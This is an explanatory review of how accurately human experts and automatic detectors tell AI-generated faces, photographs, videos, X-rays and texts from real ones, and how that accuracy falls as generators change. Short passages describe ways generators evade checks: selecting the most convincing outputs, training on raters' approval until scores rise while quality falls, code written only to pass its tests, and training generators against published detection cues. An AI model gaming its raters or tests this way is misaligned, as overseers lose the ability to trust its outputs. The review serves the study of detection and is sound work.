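# Expert judgement of AI outputs and how it fails when the generator adapts

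## What expert judgement of AI outputs is and how its accuracy is measured

Expert judgement of AI outputs means having people with relevant training or experience examine what an AI system produces and give a verdict on it. For example, a journal reviewer may decide whether a machine wrote a manuscript, a mathematician may check a proof for errors, and a software maintainer may review a proposed change to a program. Institutions rely on these checks because they require no special equipment or help from the company that built the system, and because experts can explain their verdicts.

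The generator is the AI system together with its prompt (the instructions a user gives it) and any extra training. Generators change because companies often replace them, users instruct them to write or draw differently, and developers train many of them on human approval. An expert who learned to recognise one generator's output may soon face output that looks different. Researchers have largely used methods that psychologists developed to study perception to measure how accurate experts are and how much of that accuracy remains when the generator changes.

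### Origin, quality and correctness

Experts judge an output's origin (whether a machine made it), its quality (whether it is good) and its correctness (whether it is true or works). These properties can vary independently. For example, a well-written radiology report can miss a fracture, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

Judgements of origin, correctness and quality also differ in whether they have a ground truth, a correct answer that can be known independently of the judge. Origin has one because an item's history is a fact. An experimenter who generated half the portraits in a test, for example, knows which half. Outside the laboratory, that history may be impossible to recover, and there is no clear answer for a text that a person drafted and a machine rewrote. Correctness also has a ground truth, though the effort needed to check it varies. A computer can check a formal proof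 line by line, and a program either returns the right result for a given input or doesn't. Quality has no ground truth, so if ten editors prefer one story to another, their preference can only be scored against other readers' opinions. Studies of quality therefore report preferences and agreement, and "accuracy" in these studies can only mean matching a panel.

Judges make mistakes when they confuse these properties. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell machine-made from human-made content. In several of them, on personal statements for medical training and on surgical manuscripts, evaluators often took the machine's text for human work and also rated it as better. A reader who correctly judges a machine's text to be well written, but treats good writing as a sign of a human author, will get its origin wrong.

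### Kinds of expertise

The word "expert" covers skill in the subject, experience with AI outputs, and training for the detection task. A person can have any of these without the others.

Expertise in a subject does little to prepare people to judge whether AI wrote a text. Among the studies that Ramos collected, oral and maxillofacial surgeons correctly identified the authorship of full-length manuscripts in their own field 54% of the time, and medical school admissions readers did so for 56% of application essays. University lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Across the studies of application statements and academic writing, average accuracy was 58%, where guessing would give about 50%. In one exception, two raters of applicants to a physical therapy programme reached 97% and 99%. Most of these panels were small (20 surgeons, 17 admissions readers), and Ramos screened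 only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The overall pattern is still fairly consistent, and it is unsurprising because training in a subject doesn't teach people how language models write.

Experience with AI outputs seems to matter much more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had nine people judge 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Five of the nine often used language models for writing, and on average they flagged 92.7% of the AI articles as AI-written. The other four, who had little or no experience with these models, flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and about half of the human-written ones. Nobody received training or feedback. The inexperienced judges were still confident (4.03 on a five-point scale, against 4.39 for the experienced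 judges), so a judge's confidence is a poor guide to their experience.

Training for the task can help, but in one study it worked best at teaching people to spot the flaws of one particular generator. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, gave 524 people short videos and practice questions about the visual flaws in generated faces. People who studied the flaws of GPT-5's images improved from 82% to 94% on single pictures from that generator. People who took a general course covering five generators stayed at about 75%, and the course lowered their accuracy on pictures from another system, Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 88% to 81%.

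### Hit rates, false alarm rates and sensitivity

A judge who answers "AI" to everything catches every fake but also flags every genuine item, so describing a judge's accuracy takes two numbers. The hit rate (H) is the share of AI-made or faulty items that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate (F) is the share of genuine or sound items that the judge wrongly flags. Wixted (2026) notes in *Signal Detection Theory* that researchers still mistakenly test people on only one kind of item, which leaves the false alarm rate unknown.

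Signal detection theory, the framework that Wixted describes, starts from the idea that every item gives the judge some strength of evidence. Fakes produce stronger evidence of fakery on average than genuine items do, but both vary, and the two ranges overlap. The judge sets a threshold, the criterion, and answers "AI" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Two quantities then describe the judge. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

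d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell) curve. Response bias, written c, is the judge's general leaning towards one answer. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give it as

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

so that a positive value means a leaning towards "genuine" and a negative value a leaning towards "AI".

If a judge flags 75 of 100 fakes and 25 of 100 genuine items, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.25) is −0.674, so d′ is about 1.35 and c is zero. A d′ of zero would mean guessing. Under the theory's standard assumptions, this judge, shown one fake and one genuine item side by side, would pick out the fake about 83% of the time. Studies of automatic detectors often report the same measure as AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI-made item above a random genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 means guessing.

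The percentage of correct answers doesn't separate sensitivity from bias. Wixted compares two imaginary people in a memory test. One scores 84%, with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%. The other scores 74%, with a hit rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 50%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, so they discriminate equally well, but the lower scorer is more willing to say yes.

Judgements of AI-generated faces show why it is useful to measure the ability to tell real from fake (d′) separately from a leaning towards one answer (c). *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary volunteers recruited online flagged only 31% of generated faces. They leaned towards answering "real" (c of 0.34), but that alone doesn't explain the low figure, because their d′ was −0.49. They called real photographs fake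 more often than generated faces, which means that they picked up some difference between the two but misinterpreted it. "Super-recognizers", people with exceptional face recognition skills, had a similar leaning and a d′ of 0.02, no better than guessing. In separate groups given about five minutes of training, the leaning disappeared, and d′ was 0.74 for super-recognizers and −0.07 for ordinary volunteers. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) also found a leaning towards "human" in judgements of social media posts.

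d′ has limits of its own. It is free of response bias only if the evidence from both kinds of item follows a normal curve with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no answers cannot test this; researchers need graded ratings for that. The formula also breaks down at perfect scores, because z of 0 or 1 is infinite. A common repair treats a perfect score on n items as half an error. With 30 fakes and 30 genuine items, a flawless judge then gets a d′ of about 4.3, and a test of that size cannot show anything higher.

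### When fakes are rare

Experimenters usually make half of the test items fake. In practice the share may be far lower, which makes a flagged item less likely to be fake. Suppose the judge with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 25% reviews 1,000 items, of which 2% are fake. On average, the judge would flag 15 of the 20 fake items and 245 of the 980 real ones, so only about 6% of the flagged items would be fake.

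| | Fake | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 245 | 260 |
| Passed | 5 | 735 | 740 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 15 of the 260 flags are right, about 6%. If each flag leads to an accusation, the judge accuses about sixteen honest people for every guilty one. If the judge demands stronger evidence, lowering the false alarm rate to 1% with the same d′, a quarter of the flags are right, but the hit rate drops to about 16%. To still catch 75% of fakes and be right in half of all flags, the judge would need a false alarm rate of about 1.5%, which requires a d′ of roughly 2.8, twice this judge's.

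The calculation also assumes that judges behave the same way when fakes are rare, but research on visual search suggests they don't. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people become less willing to report a target when targets are scarce, and both hits and false alarms fall. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) likewise analyses the effect as a shift of criterion, and notes that the real share of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks is well below 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. None of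 this work dealt with AI outputs, so the size of the effect for fakes is unknown, but a hit rate measured on a test with 50% fakes probably overstates the share a judge will catch when only one output in fifty is fake.

### Agreement between experts

Where no ground truth exists, as with quality, researchers fall back on asking whether experts agree. Raw agreement overstates the case, because two people who both accept most things will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

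κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two editors read the same 100 stories. Each accepts 70, and they give the same verdict on 80, with both accepting 60 and both rejecting 20. If each had accepted 70% at random, they would be expected to agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the stories. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. The editors disagree on 20% of the stories, which is about 52% lower than the 42% expected by chance.

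Kappa depends heavily on how often each expert says yes. If each editor had accepted 90 of the 100 stories and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 82% and kappa slightly negative. Vanbelle and colleagues also describe measures of agreement for each verdict separately, which can be more informative than overall agreement. In the original example, the editors agree on 86% of acceptances but only 67% of rejections.

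Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong if they trust the same misleading sign. The two physical therapy raters in Ramos's review agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92, but this alone did not show that they were right. That was established by comparing their answers with a ground truth, against which they were 97% and 99% accurate.

### Cues

A cue is a feature of an output that a judge uses as evidence for a verdict. Some cues are part of the property being judged. For example, a step in a proof that does not follow from the previous one is itself a fault, so repairing it removes the cue and improves the proof. Other cues only accompany the property. The experienced judges in the study by Russell and colleagues relied on words that language models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and on formulaic structures such as vaguely optimistic conclusions. Replacing the words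 and rewriting the conclusion would remove these cues, but the article would still be machine-written.

An item's origin is a fact about its history, so every visible feature of the finished item only accompanies its origin, and someone can in principle remove them all. Judges of correctness have an advantage because any error lies somewhere in the output, but they lose it when they run short of time and go by confident tone or tidy notation. For quality, it is hard to distinguish features that are part of it from those that only accompany it. Ramos argues that admissions committees have long treated polished prose as a sign of a suitable candidate, which favoured applicants who could pay for editing well before language models existed.

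Accompanying cues also tend to belong to one family of generators. Guo and colleagues inspected 100 faces from each of five systems. Three of the systems use an older technique, generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator is trained against a network trained to detect its images. In those three, more than half of the faces with eyeglasses had mismatched left and right sides. The researchers found no such mismatch in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5, so an examiner who had learned to check the glasses would have found nothing wrong with them. An overly perfect look appeared in more than half of the images from those two newer systems and in none from the other three.

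### How generators adapt

Adaptation is any change in a generator or its outputs, intended or not, that alters the cues judges rely on. In signal detection theory, a successful adaptation moves the fakes closer to the genuine items. If it cuts the example judge's d′ from 1.35 to 0.5 and the judge keeps the same criterion, the hit rate falls from 75% to 43%, while the false alarm rate stays at 25% because the genuine items have not changed. The judge therefore hears no more complaints from honest authors than before, and nobody notices the additional missed fakes unless someone supplies the ground truth.

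Adaptations differ in how directly they act on the judges' evidence. The least direct is a new generator that its makers did not design to fool judges. Its cues differ from those of older generators, and the change can make judging easier. In a study by Guo and colleagues, participants who had not yet been trained correctly judged single images about 89% of the time when the fakes came from Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, and about 57% of the time when they came from StyleGAN2, from 2020.

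Selection, in which a person produces many outputs and keeps only the most convincing, is stronger and requires no change to the generator. If a judge catches 75% of fakes and each output is an independent try, the chance that at least one of ten gets past the judge is 94%. The person selecting still has to guess which one, but people seem able to do so. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which participants had particular trouble recognising AI texts after a human had picked the best ones.

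A user can also prompt the generator to avoid a list of cues. This works only for cues that someone has put into words, and it depends on how well the generator follows the instruction. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, can also change patterns in the output that no one has listed. A model fine-tuned on one novelist's work picks up features of the prose that neither the trainer nor the judge could name.

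The generator adapts most directly when it is trained on the judges' own ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then train the generator to score well with the reward model. This pushes the generator toward whatever sways the judges, including accompanying cues that they do not know they use. With enough of this training, the scores can keep rising after the real quality has begun to fall, which is called over-optimisation. This ranking orders the forms of adaptation by the pressure they put on the judges' cues and does not predict the damage in each case. For example, a large jump between two generators may fool more experts than a clumsy prompt does.

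### Technical verification and adversarial testing

Technical verification replaces the expert's impression with a defined procedure. A watermark reader checks for a hidden pattern that the generator's maker planted in the output. A signed record uses cryptography to document where a file came from, a proof checker confirms that each step follows from stated rules, and a test suite runs a program on prepared inputs. Improving an output's style does not change these results. However, each procedure establishes less than people usually want to know. Watermarking, as Russell and colleagues note, needs the cooperation of the company that provides the model, and a missing watermark does not prove that a human wrote the text. A test suite covers only the inputs its writers thought to include. Automatic detectors, programs trained to tell AI outputs from human ones, follow a fixed procedure but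 rely on accompanying cues much as human judges do. Guo and colleagues point out that these detectors are often less accurate on unfamiliar generators. There is also a mathematical limit on how well any detector can perform as machine text comes to resemble human text.

Adversarial testing measures how well a check works against an opponent who is trying to defeat it. An ordinary accuracy figure comes from a fixed set of items, usually from a generator that nobody had adapted to fool the judges. An adversarial test has to specify what the opponent knows about the check, how many attempts it gets, and whether it sees the verdict after each one. A judge who stops a single blind attempt three times out of four may do far worse against someone who can submit a thousand versions and learn from every rejection. Technical checks need adversarial testing too. A watermark may survive copying but disappear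 when someone rewords the text, and a program can pass every test in a suite because its author, human or machine, wrote it only to pass those tests.

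## Trained observers and AI-generated faces, photographs and videos

People have more practice looking at faces than at almost anything else, and some police forces use super-recognizers, who are unusually good at matching and remembering faces, to look for suspects. Most research on whether people can learn to spot AI images tests them on portraits. More recent studies have tested intelligence analysts on photographs of people in wider scenes, and students on video.

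### Super-recognizers and five minutes of training

Gray and colleagues ran four experiments with 283 super-recognizers and 381 people of ordinary ability. The super-recognizers had each scored in roughly the top 2% on at least three tests of face memory or face matching. The experiments used 80 real portraits from Flickr and 80 faces generated by StyleGAN3, then the newest version of a well-known generative adversarial network. Nobody in the pictures wore glasses or a hat, so viewers could not look for mismatched frames.

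In one task, people saw a single face for up to ten seconds and judged whether it was real. In the other, they saw a real face beside a generated one of the same apparent gender and ethnicity and had to pick out the generated one. The paired task removes any bias towards answering "real", because every pair contains exactly one generated face.

Two of the experiments began with about five minutes of training. Participants saw six generated faces with captions describing errors, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly. They then judged ten practice faces, learning after each one whether they were right, and looked at the errors again. Different people took part in each experiment.

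| | Super-recognizers | Ordinary viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Generated faces flagged, no training | 41% | 31% |
| Generated faces flagged, after training | 64% | 51% |
| Pairs judged correctly, no training | 54% | 42% |
| Pairs judged correctly, after training | 64% | 48% |

The ordinary viewers in the table came from an online recruitment site. A second untrained group, from the laboratory's list of volunteers, did almost exactly as badly (30% and 42%).

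Only the trained super-recognizers reliably did better on the pairs than the 50% expected from guessing. Even they mistook more than a third of the generated faces shown singly for real ones.

Training helped super-recognizers and other viewers by similar amounts. Gray and colleagues infer that noticing rendering errors doesn't explain super-recognizers' greater accuracy, since people who already noticed the errors would have gained less from being taught about them. Taking more time doesn't seem to explain it either. Super-recognizers spent longer on each single face than the viewers recruited online (2.2 seconds against 1.6), but the laboratory's volunteers were as slow as the super-recognizers and no more accurate than the online viewers.

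The lesson raised super-recognizers' hit rate by more than ten percentage points on 55 of the 80 generated faces. But the lesson depends on visible errors, and Gray and colleagues review discouraging earlier research on passport photographs that blend several people's faces. Training helped people spot these blends when they had blurred hair and jawlines. When another team removed those flaws and taught subtler signs, such as smooth skin, training made no difference.

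*People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a similar test by researchers at UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University, who first removed visibly flawed images. The 36 super-recognizers narrowly beat the 89 other participants, although some of the others outscored some super-recognizers. People were confident whether or not they were accurate. A bank that hired super-recognizers to check profile pictures would probably gain much less than their record with real faces suggests.

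### Why untrained viewers do worse than guessing

Untrained viewers notice a difference between the faces but misread it. They scored 42% on the pairs and would have scored 58% if they had reversed every answer.

In the usual explanation, people represent faces as points in a mental space, with the average face at the centre and unusual faces towards the edge. On any one dimension, most real faces lie near the middle. A generator trained on many photographs picks up this concentration and strengthens it, so its faces are more typical than most people's. Viewers find such faces familiar and well proportioned, and they take both qualities as signs of a real person. Psychologists call the result AI hyperrealism. The same explanation would also account for the super-recognizers' small advantage. Earlier work cited by Gray and colleagues found that super-recognizers gave less weight to how familiar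 or memorable a face seemed. Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, describes the over-average look as a clue that super-recognizers detect subconsciously.

Not all AI faces have this effect. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 people 20 real faces and 20 generated by Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Viewers had less than three seconds per face but got 65% right, with a d′ of 0.85. They judged real faces to be real more often than they did generated faces, the opposite of hyperrealism. They also thought the generated faces would stand out slightly more in a crowd, whereas the theory predicts they would stand out less.

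The generator may explain the difference. Rehman and colleagues found that untrained viewers flagged about 89% of faces from one diffusion model but only 25% from StyleGAN2, the predecessor of StyleGAN3. Guo and colleagues also found that people did better on Stable Diffusion 3.5 than on StyleGAN2. The ethnicity of the faces may matter too. Ivory and colleagues used a diverse set of faces, while an influential earlier demonstration of hyperrealism used only white ones. Participants in Gray's experiments tended to do better on non-white faces. The below-chance scores therefore seem to be a feature of StyleGAN portraits, perhaps mainly those of white people, and are a poor guide to AI faces in general.

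### Teaching errors and teaching impressions

Training people to spot rendering errors often makes them more suspicious of everything. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, had 184 people judge 32 faces each. Halfway through, 95 of them learned to inspect a face region by region for errors, while the other 89 could take a coffee break. The trained group's accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.1%, while the control group's stayed at about 68%. The final 2.8-point gap between the groups was not statistically significant.

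Overall accuracy changed little because two large changes partly offset each other. After training, the hit rate on generated faces rose from 57% to 79%, but accuracy on real faces fell from 78% to 63%. Calculated from these averages, sensitivity (d′) rose only from about 0.9 to 1.1, while response bias moved from 0.30 to −0.24, from favouring "real" to favouring "AI". Participants did learn something about the StyleGAN2 faces, because their hit rate on those rose from 25% to 63%, much more than their false alarm rate did. But each half of the test contained only four of those faces, so this result is fragile.

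Chen, Seo and colleagues found a similar drawback in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*. They gave 237 people lessons about errors in generated faces, an exercise showing how generated faces draw on real ones, or both. All three kinds of training improved detection of StyleGAN faces, but a second lesson about errors tended to lower accuracy on real faces. The researchers suggest that people who also study real faces are less likely to start calling everything fake.

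Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, taught 45 people to use their overall impression of a face, then tested them on faces that had not appeared in the training. Every participant improved, mean accuracy nearly doubled, and the best participants scored close to perfect. Participants' confidence also began to match their accuracy. Results from a separate group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the cause, and an online replication also succeeded.

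The training directed attention to six qualities. Generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportionate and attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable, as Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains. People needed little instruction beyond this. Clare Sutherland, a co-author, notes in the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* that some first impressions help and others mislead. Five months earlier, the announcement of the UNSW study, on which Dawel also worked, had suggested that people could not easily learn this skill.

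A group that nearly doubles its accuracy must have started at around 50% or lower, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Part of the improvement may come from people correcting a cue they had misread. Someone who gets 35% right for this reason can reach 65% by learning that the cue points the other way, without noticing anything new. This cannot explain the participants who became nearly perfect.

A programme called DISCERN-AI makes the correction explicit. According to University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), it takes 15 to 20 minutes and has three parts:

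- The first deals with cues that people read backwards. Proportionate and familiar faces are more likely to be generated, and memorable ones are more likely to be real.
- The second covers cues that people overlook, such as the polished quality of a generated image.
- The third tells people to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which don't help.

In the exercises described in the University of Southampton's project plan, trainees see a mix of real and generated faces, guess which each one is, and then learn the answer. Each block of faces focuses on a single feature.

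*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments on DISCERN-AI training with 661 people and StyleGAN2 faces. Participants scored below chance without the training and above chance after it. In two of the experiments, people who took a shortened version were still above chance in a second test 20 days later. Hit rates rose and false alarms fell, so the training did more than make participants more likely to call any face fake.

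These results look better than those of error training, but they don't show which method works better. The studies used different faces, tests and amounts of practice, and none compared the two methods on the same people. Viewers who start well below chance also have more room to improve than Rehman's participants, who started at 67%.

### Intelligence analysts and photographs of people

AI images without faces can also cause trouble. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted a generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. The rail operator halted trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. People seem to be worst at judging pictures of this kind. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of Microsoft's online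 "Real or Not" quiz. Players were right 62% of the time, doing best on portraits and struggling with natural and urban landscapes.

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues recount the bridge incident and report a test of 32 analysts who work for the United States government. The test used 97 images, some real and some generated by diffusion models. They included portraits, full-length pictures, posed groups and candid groups, but no landscapes. Each analyst judged about 40 images before a 30-minute lesson and about 40 after it, and together they made 2,544 judgements. The lesson used 50 generated and seven real images and covered errors of anatomy, style, function, physics and social context.

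Before training, the analysts scored 72%, no better than the roughly 75% that members of the public had scored on the larger collection the images came from. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics scored 63%, and those with some experience about 74%. Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). They attribute most of this to a 14-point gain on real photographs, and found no significant gain on AI images. If so, this would be unusual, because error training normally makes people worse at recognising real pictures.

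The study's own estimates point to a smaller gain, and one that came mostly on the AI images. The researchers divided the images into two sets. One group of analysts judged set A before the lesson and set B afterwards, and the other group did the reverse. The 9-point figure measures how much more the second group improved between sessions than the first. But both groups took the lesson between sessions, so this difference mostly reflects the fact that set A was easier. A fairer comparison takes each set separately and compares the analysts who saw it before the lesson with those who saw it afterwards. The published estimates, which are rounded, give these accuracies:

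| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, set A | 67% | 71% |
| Real photographs, set B | 61% | 63% |
| AI images, set A | 78% | 87% |
| AI images, set B | 77% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rises by 5 or 6 points on this comparison. The researchers' separate analysis of sensitivity and bias is consistent with this. Sensitivity (d′) rose by a statistically significant 0.36, and the analysts shifted slightly towards answering "AI". Training therefore helped the analysts without harming their judgement of real photographs. The reported gain of 40 points on portraits has the same problem as the 9-point figure. Analysts started at 69% on portraits, so a true gain of that size would take them past 100%.

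The lesson also seems to have changed what the analysts looked for. Before it, their written comments tended to name a body part or a vague feeling that something was off. Afterwards they wrote more often about objects that could not work, and one wrote that "chair seats don't levitate, usually". The second session came straight after the lesson, so the study does not show how long any of this lasts.

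### New video generators

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the generator changes. They collected 271 real clips of one person speaking in public and made 2,420 matching fakes with seven recent video generators. They generated some fakes from a written description of the real clip and others from its first frame. Student volunteers, about 118 by the researchers' estimate, judged clips from this collection and two others, Celeb-DF++ and DeepSpeak v2. Every clip lasted five seconds and had no sound.

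The students recognised 52.6% of the new fakes, against 74.5% of those in Celeb-DF++ and 69.8% of those in DeepSpeak v2. Their accuracy on real clips barely differed across the three sets (76.0%, 75.5% and 72.8% respectively), so the new fakes were harder to detect and the students had not become more inclined to call clips real.

The students called 52.6% of the new fake clips fake but only 24% of the real clips, so they were more than twice as likely to flag a fake clip as a real one. Shykula and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe 52.6% as barely above chance and choose the subtitle "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". The students' d′ fell from about 1.35 on Celeb-DF++ and 1.13 on DeepSpeak v2 to 0.77 on the new clips, a serious loss that still leaves them well above guessing. Part of the drop may come from the kind of fake, because the older collections consist largely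 of swapped or animated faces, while the new generators create the whole scene.

Automatic detectors lost more. Shykula and colleagues tested nine, all trained on a collection of manipulated faces from 2019. The detector that did best on Celeb-DF++ fell from an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.50, which is guessing. The best on the new clips reached 0.70, down from 0.90. Neither people nor programs failed evenly across the generators:

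| Generator | Fakes that people flagged | AUROC of the nine detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 0.14 to 0.67 |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | 0.29 to 0.88 |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 0.21 to 0.77 |
| Wan 2.2, from a first frame | 33.6% | 0.61 to 0.88 |
| LTX 2.3, from a first frame | 25.2% | 0.61 to 0.84 |

People flagged LTX clips about as often as real ones, so they effectively could not tell the two apart, but all nine detectors did better than guessing on the same clips. People caught three-quarters of the Grok Imagine fakes, while eight of the nine detectors scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real clips. Like viewers of StyleGAN faces, these detectors had learned cues that now misled them. People and detectors together might catch more fakes than either alone, though the study did not test this.

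The generators' makers built them to produce good video for customers. Nobody had tuned them to fool the students or the detectors, and the researchers' prompts only described each scene. The losses came from an ordinary change of product, which is the mildest kind of adaptation. Better video did not always fool more people. Of the seven generators, Grok Imagine had the highest rating on a public leaderboard, but people recognised its clips as AI-generated most often.

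Detectors can recover if developers retrain them on new material. Shykula and colleagues retrained one on clips from a single new generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on Veo 3.1, but stayed at about 0.70 on Kling 3.0. When they retrained the detector on LTX clips instead, its average score fell. Developers therefore have to choose the right examples as well as recent ones, and people who design courses for human judges probably face the same problem.

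### Whether trained impressions carry over

Dawel and colleagues argue that their method may stay useful for longer than a list of errors. A software update can stop a generator from producing malformed ears, but the drift towards a typical face comes from how generators learn. So far they have tested the method only on StyleGAN faces. In Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Dawel says the team still needs to find out whether the training works on other AI faces and to make sure its benefits last.

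Both impression-based courses teach that a distinctive face is probably real, but viewers in the study by Ivory and colleagues rated Firefly's faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones. DISCERN-AI also tells people to ignore smooth skin. Of the eight cues Ivory and colleagues asked about, only smooth skin was linked to accuracy, and people who said they relied on it more did better. Each piece of advice may be right for the generator it was developed for, but someone trained with DISCERN-AI could ignore a useful cue and trust a misleading one when judging a Firefly portrait.

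This evidence is indirect. The difference in distinctiveness was only 0.13 on a five-point scale, people are not always right about which cues they use, and nobody has yet tested trained viewers on the Firefly faces. Symmetry and proportion might still help viewers identify diffusion portraits. But the largest gains from impression training came on generators where viewers had been mistaking signs of an AI-generated face for signs of a real one. Viewers already seem to read the cues correctly with Firefly, so the same training would probably help less.

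Skill with faces doesn't seem to carry over to voices either. Ivory and colleagues also played their participants real voices and AI clones of other speakers, and accuracy was only 54%. Scores on faces predicted about 2% of the variation in scores on voices, a link that fell just short of statistical significance. Confidence carried over much more strongly than skill, but people's confidence in judging voices was a poor guide to whether they were right. An organisation that screens recorded calls would need to test its staff on voices, whatever their scores on faces.

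A program may also be able to measure a cue that a teacher can put into words. The Southampton team trained computer models on the same cues that DISCERN-AI teaches, and the models reached 94% accuracy, better than the human trainees. The cues therefore contain enough information to distinguish nearly all of the StyleGAN2 faces from real ones, and people do worse because they don't combine that information as well. Dawel defends human judges partly by arguing that detection algorithms are opaque. That objection has less force against a program that scores a short list of named qualities, since anyone can see which qualities led to a verdict.

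People who make fakes could also use such a program, by training a generator to produce faces that the program rates as real. Rehman and colleagues acknowledge that their training material might help improve face generators. The six qualities that Dawel's team teaches have appeared in a journal, in announcements from two universities and in *Scientific American*, where developers of generators can read them.

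## Radiologists and synthetic X-rays

Radiologists spend years learning to read medical images, so fake X-rays test how far detailed knowledge of real images helps people recognise imitations. The best-known test is reported in *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues, *Radiology*, March 2026). It involved 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries, with 0 to 40 years of experience, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

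The radiologists examined 264 X-rays, half of them real. One set contained 154 images of chests, spines and limbs, with fakes made by OpenAI's GPT-4o through ChatGPT. The other contained 110 chest X-rays, with fakes from RoentGen, a diffusion model developed at Stanford to generate chest X-rays from written descriptions. Rheumatology Republic's *AI-generated x-rays now fool radiologists* notes that the study's researchers first removed fakes with obvious flaws.

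### Before and after the warning

At first, the radiologists did not know what the study was about. They rated the technical quality of each image in the ChatGPT set, gave a diagnosis, and then said whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 (41%) reported that some images were AI-generated. According to Blum in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, 76% did not know that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays.

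The 41% is a share of radiologists, but some accounts have mistaken it for a share of images. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, a journal article about deepfakes, gives it as the proportion of fakes that the radiologists identified. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, it refers to seven of the 17 radiologists. To be counted, a radiologist only had to realise that the set contained fakes, not identify them. Because the sample is so small, the result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 22% to 64%.

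Even so, 41% is probably higher than a hospital could expect, because half of the images in the set were fake and the researchers asked about anything unusual. A forged X-ray in a hospital might be the only one among thousands, and nobody would ask the radiologist whether anything seemed unusual.

The researchers then told the radiologists that some images were synthetic and had them sort the same 154 into real and fake. They were right 75% of the time on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. On the RoentGen set, which they saw only after the warning, they averaged 70%, and the difference between the two averages could be due to chance. The press release gives 62% to 78% as the range of scores on that set, but according to the abstract, this is the 95% confidence interval for the average.

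In *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026), Tordjman says that one in five AI-generated X-rays escaped detection. If the radiologists therefore caught about 80% of the fakes, and their overall accuracy was 75%, they must also have called about 30% of the real X-rays fake. In a hospital where almost every X-ray is real, nearly all the X-rays they called fake would be real.

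### Reading for disease and judging origin

JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both fake and real images. But those with more years of practice were no better at spotting fakes, and neither were those who already knew more about AI.

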